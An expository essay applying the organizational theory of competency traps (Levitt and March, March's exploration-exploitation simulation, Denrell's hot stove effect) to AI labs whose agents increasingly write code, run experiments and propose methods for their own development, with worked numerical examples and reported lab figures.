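# Competency traps when AI systems help run their own development pipeline

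## What a competency trap is, and how much of a lab's work AI now does

A competency trap occurs when an organization keeps using an inferior method because it has become good at that method. Levitt and March (1988) defined the term in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations learn from experience. They had firms and public bodies in mind, and the idea now also applies to companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

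AI labs are giving more of the work of building their next model to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. Agents write training programs, run experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next. An agent that does well with one training method may use it again, and the lab's tools and data may come to fit that method, so that a better one never gets a fair test.

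### Routines and the trap

Levitt and March start from routines, which are the procedures, rules, tools and shared beliefs that an organization uses repeatedly and that outlast the people who use them. In an AI lab, routines include the default learning-rate schedule (how big a step the training program takes at each stage), the filter that removes bad web pages before training, and the belief that a certain benchmark predicts how useful a model will be.

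An organization can exploit methods it already knows to work by using and refining them, for example by tuning the existing schedule. It can also explore methods whose returns are uncertain or distant, for example by giving a month of computing time to an unproven training algorithm. Exploitation and exploration compete for the same people and chips, and March later studied the balance between them in a simulation.

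Levitt and March pointed out that routines change while an organization is still choosing among them. Simple accounts of learning leave this out and describe an organization that tries several fixed routines and keeps the one that gives good results. In Levitt and March's example, an organization learns which software systems to use while its staff get better at the ones they are using, so any comparison mixes up how good each system is with how skilled the staff are at it. If an inferior procedure happens to give good results early, the organization uses it more, improves at it, gets better results and so uses it even more. Meanwhile, its experience with the superior procedure stays "inadequate to make it rewarding to use".

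Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft factories in which the labor cost per airframe fell as the factory built more, roughly as Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant that sets how fast the factory learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old procedure costs 100 on its first use, a new one costs 80, and a is 0.2 for both. The new procedure is 20% cheaper at any equal level of practice. But after 1,000 uses the old one costs about 25, while the first use of the new one costs 80. The new procedure would take about 330 uses to match the old one's current cost, and few managers would accept that many worse results to find out that it is better.

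With other numbers the trap mostly goes away. A new procedure that starts at 40 catches up after about 10 uses. One that starts at 80 but has an a of 0.4 needs about 18. This fits Levitt and March's account, in which an organization is less likely to stick with an inferior routine when the gap in potential is large or when learning within a new routine is fast. Fast learning among routines raises the risk, presumably because the organization settles on whichever routine does best at first before it has practiced the others. They also thought traps were especially harmful where newer routines tend to be better than older ones, as in a developing technology, and AI training is one.

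### A three-part test

To say that a lab is in a competency trap is to make three claims at once:

1. The routine in use is inferior, meaning that an available alternative would do better if the lab had practiced both equally.
2. The routine scores well because the lab has practiced it.
3. The alternative loses only because the lab has not practiced it.

It takes a lot of work to show that the alternative does worse only because the lab has had less practice with it. Somebody has to use it long enough to give it a fair test, which is the work the lab was avoiding.

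Ordinary convergence on a good method can look the same from outside as a competency trap. A lab might train every model with one optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and its agents might propose that optimizer in nearly every experiment. If engineers have tuned a rival optimizer just as carefully on models of the same size and it still performs worse, the lab has lost nothing by narrowing its search. But if nobody has tuned the rival, and a few weeks of work on its settings would make it train better models with the same amount of compute, the lab is in a trap. Counting how often agents propose each optimizer can't distinguish these cases.

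A competency trap is different from overfitting to a metric. Suppose an agent runs one training program with fifty random seeds, which are starting values drawn by chance, and keeps the best run. This raises its in-loop metric, the score that it sees and tries to raise. Most of the gain disappears on a held-out evaluation, a test that the agent neither sees nor optimizes, because the agent had mostly selected for luck. A held-out evaluation is therefore a good check for overfitting, but it is a poor check for a competency trap, because the practiced routine really does perform better than the unpracticed one and will keep doing so on any fair test until somebody practices the other.

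### What agents do in each phase

The development pipeline is the work that produces a model, from deciding what to try to approving the model's use. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the pipeline's research and development work into over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modeled the list on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks.

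**Decide** covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. People still do nearly all of this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's research agents by Epoch AI's scheme, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. People at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This matters for the trap because a lab sets its exploration budget in this phase, and people mostly choose the methods that agents then gain practice with later in the pipeline.

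**Design** covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and agents have begun to do some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

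Anthropic also tested its models on smaller design choices. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and could have done better, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

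A developer outside the two big labs rates agents' design ability lower. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and agentic search, includes the team's own ratings of how autonomously AI worked at each stage, on a scale that runs up to 5. Model architecture and learning algorithms got a 2, meaning AI followed a workflow people had specified. Experimentation, monitoring and deployment engineering got a 4, meaning AI worked independently toward objectives people had set.

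**Build** covers code and datasets, and it is where agents do the most. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent output at OpenAI in January 2026. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Agents also generate and filter data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. Some building tasks are still hard for agents. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for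 its users.

**Run** covers training and evaluation runs, the hardware they use, and model serving. In the same November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally take a person two to three days. At OpenAI, researchers now take fewer such problems to human support staff.

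**Analyze** means making sense of experiments, models, deployments and work from outside the lab. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents summarize, filter and analyze the findings of model evaluations, so people learn some of what they know about a new model through an agent. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

The **Communicate** phase covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. Agents in the Anthropic safety project shared findings with one another as they worked. Epoch AI suggests that some human tasks in this phase, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, could become unnecessary if agents can share information in other ways.

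Agents can also run several phases in a row. In a research loop, an agent proposes a change to a training program, runs it and keeps the change if a score improves. Anthropic tests each new model with a miniature loop in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so it is a poor guide to real training runs, but the comparisons between models and with the human are fair.

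An automated researcher would go further, proposing methods, running the experiments and interpreting the results with little human help. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028. It said in September that it already had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

### How much of the work that adds up to

Both labs have published figures more than once, which gives some idea of the speed of change.

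| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per human workday in research | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | 5.7 (November 2026) | OpenAI; Pistillo and colleagues |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | EconoTimes |
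| Anthropic: share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | over 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic; Pistillo and colleagues |
| Anthropic: Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Pistillo and colleagues |

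OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours that agents ran and dividing by eight, so the figure measures running time. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing worth keeping, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. Running time is arguably more useful than output as a measure of practice. Agents now follow their routines for several times as many hours as the human staff work, whereas before June 2026 their total was still below that of the staff. Median use of OpenAI's coding agent in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026).

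The success rates depend more on judgment. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. For its September post, OpenAI had an AI classifier decide whether a task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether a session succeeded. In all of these figures, success means that the agent did what somebody asked, so an agent that used an inferior method counts the same as one that used the best method available.

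The 26% figure uses a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI had attached to its task list. Anthropic adopted the scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it is autonomous. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

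Pistillo and colleagues interpret the jump to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions, including safety assessments, to agents. That seems too strong, because a person still requests each level-4 task and approves it at the end, and the same report calls decision-making the least advanced part of the handover.

The one outside check on how all this affects the pace of development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to METR's *Independent Assessment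 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

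## How learning from success can fix an inferior routine in place

Much of the theory of competency traps rests on small models with invented numbers. The simplest kind has one chooser and two routines.

### One chooser and two routines

Suppose the payoff of a routine's nth use is P × n/(n + 10), where P is the routine's potential, the payoff it approaches with endless practice. The 10 is the number of uses a routine needs to reach half its potential. Routine A has a potential of 70, and the organization has used it 20 times. Routine B has a potential of 100, and nobody has used it.

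The next use of A is its 21st, so it yields 70 × 21/31, or 47.4. The first use of B would yield 100 × 1/11, or 9.1. A chooser who always takes the higher current payoff uses A, which raises A's next payoff to 48.1 and leaves B's at 9.1. The gap grows with each use of A, although B's long-run payoff is about 43% higher.

If the organization did switch, B's payoff would climb quickly and reach 50 on the 10th use. But A would also have improved with continued use, so the fair comparison is between B's nth use and A's nth further use. B is still slightly behind on its 11th use (52.4 against 52.9) and overtakes A on its 12th (54.5 against 53.3). Over its first 11 uses, B yields about 171 less in total than A would have. It doesn't make up this shortfall until its 29th use, which a chooser who looks only at the next payoff never reaches.

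Changing one number at a time shows when the trap catches the chooser.

| Change to the example | Next use of A pays | Next use of B pays | Chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 9.1 | stays with A |
| A has no past uses | 6.4 | 9.1 | takes B |
| A has one past use | 11.7 | 9.1 | stays with A |
| B's potential is 500 | 47.4 | 45.5 | stays with A |
| B's potential is 550 | 47.4 | 50.0 | takes B |
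| B has nine past uses | 47.4 | 50.0 | takes B |
| B pays half its potential by its 5th use | 47.4 | 16.7 | stays with A |
| B pays half its potential on its 1st use | 47.4 | 50.0 | takes B |

A single earlier use of A is enough to create the trap, even if somebody used A only because B didn't exist yet. Levitt and March concluded that competency traps turn near-accidents into lasting arrangements, so the survival of a routine is poor evidence that it is efficient. They gave the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline car engine as examples.

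Raising B's potential does little to make the chooser in this model switch from A. B would need a potential of about 522, more than seven times A's, because a first attempt earns only an eleventh of it. Nine uses' worth of practice with B would also be enough, and an organization might get that by hiring people who had used B elsewhere.

### Two speeds of learning

The example also shows why Levitt and March thought that fast learning between routines raises the risk and fast learning within a new one lowers it. The chooser learns between routines as fast as possible, by giving all the work to whichever routine currently yields more. Suppose a slower organization splits its work evenly for 24 rounds, whatever the early results. After using each routine 12 more times, it finds that B yields 54.5 and A yields 53.3, so even a short-sighted rule chooses B from then on. But over those 24 rounds,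 the even split yields about 18% less than A alone would have.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of learning B quickly. If B yields half its potential on the first use, the chooser switches immediately. If B takes five uses to reach that level, the chooser still stays with A, but someone who kept using B anyway would see it match A on the fifth use and outperform it on the sixth.

Competition can make fast learning between routines more dangerous. Levitt and March cite an earlier model by Herriott, Levinthal and March in which several firms divide their effort among technologies while getting better at the ones they use. The firms tended to specialize, and the faster learners tended to specialize in inferior technologies.

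### Short-sighted learning

A chooser who knew both curves and expected at least 29 more rounds would switch to B. Organizations often don't look that far ahead. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, described how learning leads them to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

The long term suffers because refining a known method gives quicker and clearer results than trying a new one. Ford spent years reducing the cost of its Model T, then had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Success at one level can also hide a problem at another. If a weapons maker's sales managers find foreign buyers when the home defense budget shrinks, its directors feel less pressure to ask whether the company should still be making weapons.

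Levinthal and March used "distant places" to mean effects outside the organization. A firm that explores pays for all its failed attempts, but its rivals can copy whatever works. If one firm paid the 171 to practice B, others could hire its trained staff and avoid most of the cost. Each firm may therefore do best by waiting for another to explore first, and if they all wait, none will explore.

Levinthal and March also called the competency trap a "success trap" and contrasted it with a failure trap, in which an organization keeps dropping new methods before they have had time to work. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones do poorly at first. In the worked example, B reaches only 33.3 after five uses. An organization that gives every new routine five uses and has a target of 47 would drop B and try another, which would probably fall short too.

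The ways out of the two traps are nearly opposite. An organization can leave the success trap if its targets rise quickly, so that results that once looked good no longer do. It can also leave if its managers come to believe, even falsely, that exploration produces very good results. The failure trap ends when targets fall quickly or the organization finds an exceptionally good alternative. Raising targets, which can end a success trap, would presumably make a failure trap worse.

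### A bias that foresight does not remove

Denrell and Le Mens (2020) showed in *Revisiting the competency trap* that learners can fall into the trap without being short-sighted. They compared alternatives that start well and get worse with practice against alternatives that start badly and improve, with the same expected value for both. Even a rational learner with foresight, following the best possible strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation, learned to prefer the ones that started well.

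Learners can get stuck with an inferior routine because they correct their overestimates of a routine but not their underestimates. Someone who overrates a routine keeps using it and finds out how good it is, but someone who underrates it stops using it and gets no new results to correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They offered it as an alternative to the view that people and organizations resist change because of their character or culture.

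Suppose a routine yields 30 or 70 with equal odds each time, so it is worth 50 on average, and the organization already has another that reliably yields 45. Learners try the uncertain routine once and drop it if it yields less than 45. Half of them get 30, drop the routine and go on believing it is worth 30. The other half keep using it and learn that it is worth 50. The average belief is then 40, below the true value of 50, even though no learner has made an error of reasoning.

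More exploration reduces the damage. If learners gave up only after four bad results in a row at the start, one in 16 would wrongly drop the routine instead of one in two. But when the routine really is bad, each extra trial risks another poor result, so even the best strategy eventually stops trying it. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias also appears when a learner uses the apparently worse alternative less often without avoiding it completely.

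Routines that improve with practice are especially exposed to this bias, because their first results are worse than their eventual ones. Denrell describes the outcome as a rational "competency trap". The alternatives that Denrell and Le Mens compared are equally good, so a learner who picks either one loses nothing on average. But the same bias could presumably also lead a learner to reject an alternative that is slightly better but slower to improve. An organization can also end up with an inferior routine after exploring sensibly, because finding the better one would have taken more resources than seemed worthwhile in advance.

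### Fifty people and a shared code

All of these models have a single chooser, whereas an organization has many people who learn from one another. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated that case as follows:

1. The program draws a "reality" with 30 dimensions, each set to +1 or −1 with equal odds. Each dimension is like a yes-or-no question with a right answer.
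2. Each of 50 people gets a belief on every dimension, which is +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) with equal odds. The organization also has a code, meaning its shared rules and beliefs, which starts at 0 on everything.
3. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁. March calls this socialization.
4. The program also finds the people who match reality on more dimensions than the code does. If most of them disagree with the code on some dimension, the code moves to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number in this group who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. With p₂ at 0.5 and k at 3, the probability is 87.5%.
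5. The process repeats until all the people and the code agree on everything, after which nothing changes.

March ran each setting 80 times and averaged the results. Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. People improve by copying the organizational code, and the code improves by copying people who happen to be right more often, though it also copies their mistakes.

The organization ended up knowing more when socialization was slow. Each person gains by copying the code quickly, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average person is, but the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. People keep a belief that the code contradicts for about 1.1 periods on average when p₁ is 0.9, compared with ten periods when p₁ is 0.1. At the faster rate, many correct minority beliefs disappear before the code picks them up. The results were best by far when the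 code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code.

A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. When everyone has a p₁ of 0.5, people give up a dissenting belief after about two periods. If half the group has a p₁ of 0.1 and half has 0.9, the average is the same, but the slow half keep a dissenting belief for about ten periods. The slow learners supplied most of the useful variety, while the fast learners got most of the benefit. Nobody therefore has a personal reason to learn slowly, and an organization that lets its staff choose how fast to learn may end up with too few slow learners.

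### What happens when the world changes

March then let reality change instead of keeping it fixed. Each dimension had a 2% chance of flipping in each period, and p₁ and p₂ were both 0.5. The code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than guessing.

The reason is that people and code still converge, and once they agree they have no way to detect a change. Beliefs that have stopped changing lose 4% of their remaining advantage over guessing each period, because each flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Half of the advantage is left after about 17 periods, and about 13% after 50.

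Turnover prevented this. When each person had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because some of what they knew was not already in the code. March pointed out that the benefit depends on whom the organization hires, and recruits who already agree with the code would add much less.

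March's simulation doesn't model improvement through practice, since a belief doesn't become truer the longer people hold it. It shows search narrowing rather than a competency trap, and this narrowing can leave an organization with bad beliefs even if nobody has become skilled at anything.

### How well March's results hold up

March's 1991 paper has more than 20,000 citations on Google Scholar, but *Revisiting James March (1991)* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2018) found that few of the scholars who cite March have extended his simulation. The few extensions have changed some of its lessons.

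*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) worked from March's original program and looked more closely at turnover. In a stable world, the best turnover rate was only about 1% per period, or one person out of 50 every two periods. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. Faster socialization went from reducing knowledge to increasing it once turnover exceeded about 3% in the stable world and 10% in the changing one, because newcomers kept bringing in variety and the others needed to learn quickly from the code.

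Rodan also let people experiment by changing a belief at random. In the changing world, this sustained learning only when people could experiment on anything, including questions the organization considered settled. When they could experiment only on questions where the code contained no belief, knowledge stayed below 10%, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect match. Limiting experiments to open questions worked poorly in this model because the organization settled questions too early and then never tested the answers.

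A more damaging criticism concerns people's starting beliefs. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from March's description and ran each setting 10,000 times. They reproduced March's results using his starting beliefs, of which a third are right, a third wrong and a third neutral. They then replaced 15% of each person's beliefs with wrong ones, leaving about 28% right and 43% wrong.

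The main result reversed. The code ended up right on around 17% of dimensions when about seven-eighths of the group learned slowly, and on around 35% when about seven-eighths learned fast. With March's starting beliefs, it had been right on over 70%. Fast learning became better once starting knowledge was about 10% below March's level.

Early changes to the code explain the reversal. A majority vote makes the code worse when most people with an opinion are wrong, and by the end of the second period the code was wrong on 84% of dimensions and right on 7%. Almost anyone's beliefs were then more accurate than the code, so people with very poor beliefs could join the group whose votes changed it. The slow learners lost more of their correct beliefs in this case because the organization took longer to settle, which exposed them to the bad code for longer. Keeping variety for longer therefore helps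 only if the organization can tell reasonably well which of its dissenters are right.

Chanda and colleagues also obtained March's program and found steps that the paper had not described. They left these steps out because they judged that they conflicted with the theory. This changed the numbers slightly but not the overall pattern.

Chanda and colleagues contrast their results with those of Posen and Levinthal, who modeled a single chooser facing several slot machines with unknown odds. In that model, an even split between exploration and exploitation was best in a stable world. Faster change favored more exploitation, probably because information about an untried machine goes out of date sooner when the odds keep changing. March's result about turnover therefore doesn't establish a general rule that change calls for more exploration.

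### Success that teaches the wrong lesson

In the two-routine example, practice makes A better, but an organization can also become attached to a routine that does nothing for it. Levitt and March called this superstitious learning, in which people feel sure that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions caused the results. In very good times almost any routine seems to work, so an organization that always succeeds becomes committed to whatever it happened to do early on. An organization that always fails keeps changing routines, even though none of them caused the failures.

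Giving up the routine does not hurt results if the attachment to it is superstitious, but if it is a competency trap, results get worse for a while, and managers may take this as proof that they were right to keep the routine.

Levinthal and March thought that promotion made such mistakes worse. Organizations promote people who have succeeded, and some of those people were lucky. The people in charge have therefore seen fewer failures than they should expect in future, so they tend to underestimate risks.

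Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for this problem in bank mergers. The buyer usually absorbs the bank it has bought, which makes it hard to measure how well the purchase turned out. Managers may then take the number of deals they have done as a sign of their skill. Zollo used the term "confidence trap" for cases where confidence grows faster than competence.

One of Zollo's examples is Banc One, which was experienced at moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. It then bought a Colorado bank that was already partway through changing systems. Banc One tried to finish that change and carry out its own conversion at the same time, and a long period of instability followed.

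Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States in 1996. Of the 164 that qualified, 51 replied. The final analysis covered 167 acquisitions made between 1986 and 1995 by 29 banks, each of which had made at least five. Zollo measured each acquisition's outcome by comparing the buyer's stock return over 36 months with that of a group of companies of similar size and similar ratio of market value to book value.

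The more highly managers rated their bank's earlier acquisitions, the worse the next one did. Regression to the mean could explain this, since an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But the relationship also grew stronger as banks gained experience, which regression to the mean doesn't obviously explain. The relationship was weaker in banks whose past acquisitions had been more varied, and in banks that wrote down what they had learned, for example in integration manuals and reviews of completed deals.

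The study's sample is small and leans toward large banks that made frequent acquisitions. The banks averaged nearly six in ten years, so the stock return over the 36 months after one deal would often reflect another deal, along with everything else the bank did. The study tests whether managers overrated themselves, but it doesn't compare the routines they used with better ones they could have practiced.

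Failure rates among Illinois banks are more direct evidence about the competency trap. Recent experience of competition made the banks stronger, but experience from the more distant past made them more likely to fail. The theory predicts this if old competition trained banks in routines that no longer suited their market. But a failure rate doesn't show which routine was at fault, or whether the bank would have survived with a different one.

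## The case that AI-run research will fall into the trap

Banks and carmakers take years to get stuck with a routine because people build up practice slowly. AI agents can put in far more hours of practice, so a lab that uses them to do its research could get stuck much faster. March's simulation of 50 people and a shared code can help explain this worry in detail.

### March's model with copies in place of people

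| In March's simulation | In a lab run by agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A code of shared rules and beliefs | The codebase, the leaderboard, shared notes and the model's own weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Analogy |
| 50 people with independent starting beliefs | Copies of one model with identical weights | Common practice, though a lab can mix models |
| Slow learners, who keep a dissenting belief for about ten periods | Agents that read shared findings and can adopt them at once | Anthropic has observed the sharing; instant adoption is an assumption |
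| Newcomers with random beliefs | A new model, trained partly on data that older models wrote or filtered | Apollo Research reports the use of such data; the loss of variety is an assumption |

In the extreme case, all 50 members of the simulated organization start with the same beliefs, of which ten are right, ten are wrong and ten are blank. The code starts out blank, so every member has more right beliefs than the code does, and they all vote the same way. The code almost certainly adopts all their beliefs in the first period, including the ten mistakes. The members and the code then agree, so no beliefs change after that. The organization ends up right on a third of the questions, the same share each member had right at the start. When the members started with independent beliefs, it ended up right on more than 70%.

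Real copies differ more than this, because a model's output is partly random and agents with different instructions or files will do different things. But two agents can write very different programs while sharing a belief about which methods are worth trying, and the organizational code in March's model can learn only from differences in belief.

The weights also appear on both sides of the analogy, because they are part of the organization's shared beliefs and every agent carries them. In March's simulation, a person can keep beliefs that differ from the code for a while, whereas an agent can ignore the shared notes but not its own weights.

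March's warning about recruits who already agree with the code applies even when a new model generation replaces all the copies at once, because the new model learns from much of the same text as the old one. The reversal that Chanda and colleagues found also gives little reason to expect AI-run research to avoid the trap. Fast learning did better in their version when people started out mostly wrong, but a model trained on the research literature presumably starts out mostly right.

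A second model in March's paper, about competition, strengthens the case. When an organization has one rival, only its average performance affects its chance of winning. As the number of rivals grows, the spread of its results matters more, because only the best result wins. March thought that computer-based decision tools would often reduce this spread faster than they raised the average. This would help an organization avoid coming last, but could make it less likely to come first.

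In research, one very good training method can be worth more than many mediocre ones. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of finding such a method. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten projects instead pursue the same idea, and that idea has a 20% chance of working, each project is twice as likely to succeed, but the lab's overall chance is only 20%.

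### Why experiments might not be enough

An experiment tests only the method somebody chose to try, under the conditions they set. This weakens the most obvious objection to applying March's model here, which is that the people in the model never observe reality, while agents can run experiments in minutes.

**Agents may propose what they have read about most.** A language model learns from text, and some training methods appear in thousands of papers while others appear in only a few. The model has also seen more working code for the popular methods, so its first attempt at one of them probably has fewer bugs. It would then inherit both the research community's preference for these methods and its experience with them.

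There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that proposals in its research loops leaned toward changes to the optimizer and learning rate, and that their descriptions grew more like published machine-learning abstracts. The paper cautions that this similarity doesn't prove the model was retrieving ideas from its training data. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that agents' ideas stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did.

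**Loops keep whatever quickly raises the score.** A test run in a research loop may last only five minutes, and a change survives only if it raises the score by more than a noise threshold. The loop therefore behaves like the short-sighted chooser in the two-routine example. A small adjustment to A can pass the test immediately, but B scores worse than A on its first try, so the loop restores the old code. Any later attempt at B starts from that code with only a summary of the failed run, so practice with B hardly accumulates.

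The short run also introduces a bias, because a method that learns slowly at first but finishes ahead will lose a five-minute comparison. The acceptance rule is visible in the loop's code, but the claim that it has led a lab to discard a better method is still conjecture.

**Infrastructure work on the current method can make the next one look worse.** This part of the case is theoretical, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the current method needs 100 units of compute and a new one needs 60 when engineers have put equal effort into both. Agents then spend a month making the current method's code twice as fast, so it needs only 50. The new method now appears to need 20% more compute, although the same work would have brought it down to 30. Agents are good at this sort of speedup, so the gap could open quickly.

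Written instructions for agents can have the same effect. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes storing an organization's proven procedures as "skills" that coding agents follow, and warns that an organization with many skills may fall into a competency trap. As one safeguard, agents use general reasoning where no skill exists. In Rodan's simulation, experimenting only on open questions did not sustain learning in a changing field, which suggests that this safeguard would be weak under those conditions. The paper's other safeguards, giving agents more freedom on low-risk tasks and having staff contribute new skills, could also apply to settled questions.

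### Replacing many decision-makers with one

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) made a related argument about organizations in general in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. People develop different ways of acting because they deal with the world directly and reason about what they find, whereas a machine-learning system relies on formal statistical analysis. They argue that if such a system takes over decisions, the organization risks having less variety in its routines and less causal, contextual and general knowledge about them. Both losses could worsen the short-sightedness that Levinthal and March described, though Balasubramanian and colleagues expect the size of the effect to depend on circumstances.

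Balasubramanian (2024), in *In the News and Trending*, gives the example of a business with 100 applicants for a job. A model trained on past decisions can pick the best five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern. Because the business never sees how the rejected candidate would have done, the hot stove effect would keep it from correcting the mistake. Several managers choosing separately would also make mistakes, but different ones, and some of their unusual choices would turn out well, so the business would learn from them.

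The argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements. Balasubramanian notes that the research did not consider generative AI. An agent that can suggest a cause and run an experiment to check it is much less limited than a hiring model, so the point about causal knowledge applies poorly to AI labs. The point about variety applies better, because a lab may be replacing the judgment of many researchers with that of one model.

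### What happens when models include machine learners

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) adds machine learners to March's simulation, with more hopeful results. The machines take in knowledge from people, learn independently and add what they learn to the organization's shared knowledge. Adding them reduced the need for people to explore. Relying on the machines' knowledge could also help in a turbulent environment if the organization invested heavily in setting them up and coordinated them well with people. Human adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but did harm under some conditions.

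The result depends on the machines learning independently. A machine that learns separately from the staff adds a new source of disagreement, much like March's newcomers, so people can safely explore less while the machine explores. If the machines draw on the same beliefs as everyone else and people still cut back on exploring, nobody explores. *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning* (Zhang, 2023) extended the simulation by adding trust between people and machines, which affects how much knowledge passes between them.

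A real case also offers some hope. In *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, Sturm (2023) studied a group of human traders who worked alongside a trading system that learned from its results. Together they could outperform either alone, apparently because each learned from the other. This is only one case, though, and people were still making trades.

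*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) uses a different model, in which agents make a series of yes-or-no decisions. An agent tends to decide well if a weighted average of its past decisions clears a threshold, and badly if it doesn't. The "human" type gives recent decisions more weight, while the "AI" type weights everything in its memory equally. Suppose an agent inherits four bad decisions followed by one good one, with bad decisions scored 0, good ones scored 1, and a threshold of one half. The AI type's average is 0.2, so it tends to make another bad decision. If the human type gives the latest decision 60% of the weight, its average is 0.6, so it tends to make a good one.

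The AI type therefore amplifies whatever it inherits. Joint results were best when it followed a human who had done well. When the human had done badly, an agent that ignored history and chose at random did better than the AI type. If the same held in a lab, the methods people hand over to agents would be very important. But the result follows closely from the memory rule, and Sen and Jakkaraju state that real AI systems don't update by equal-weight averaging.

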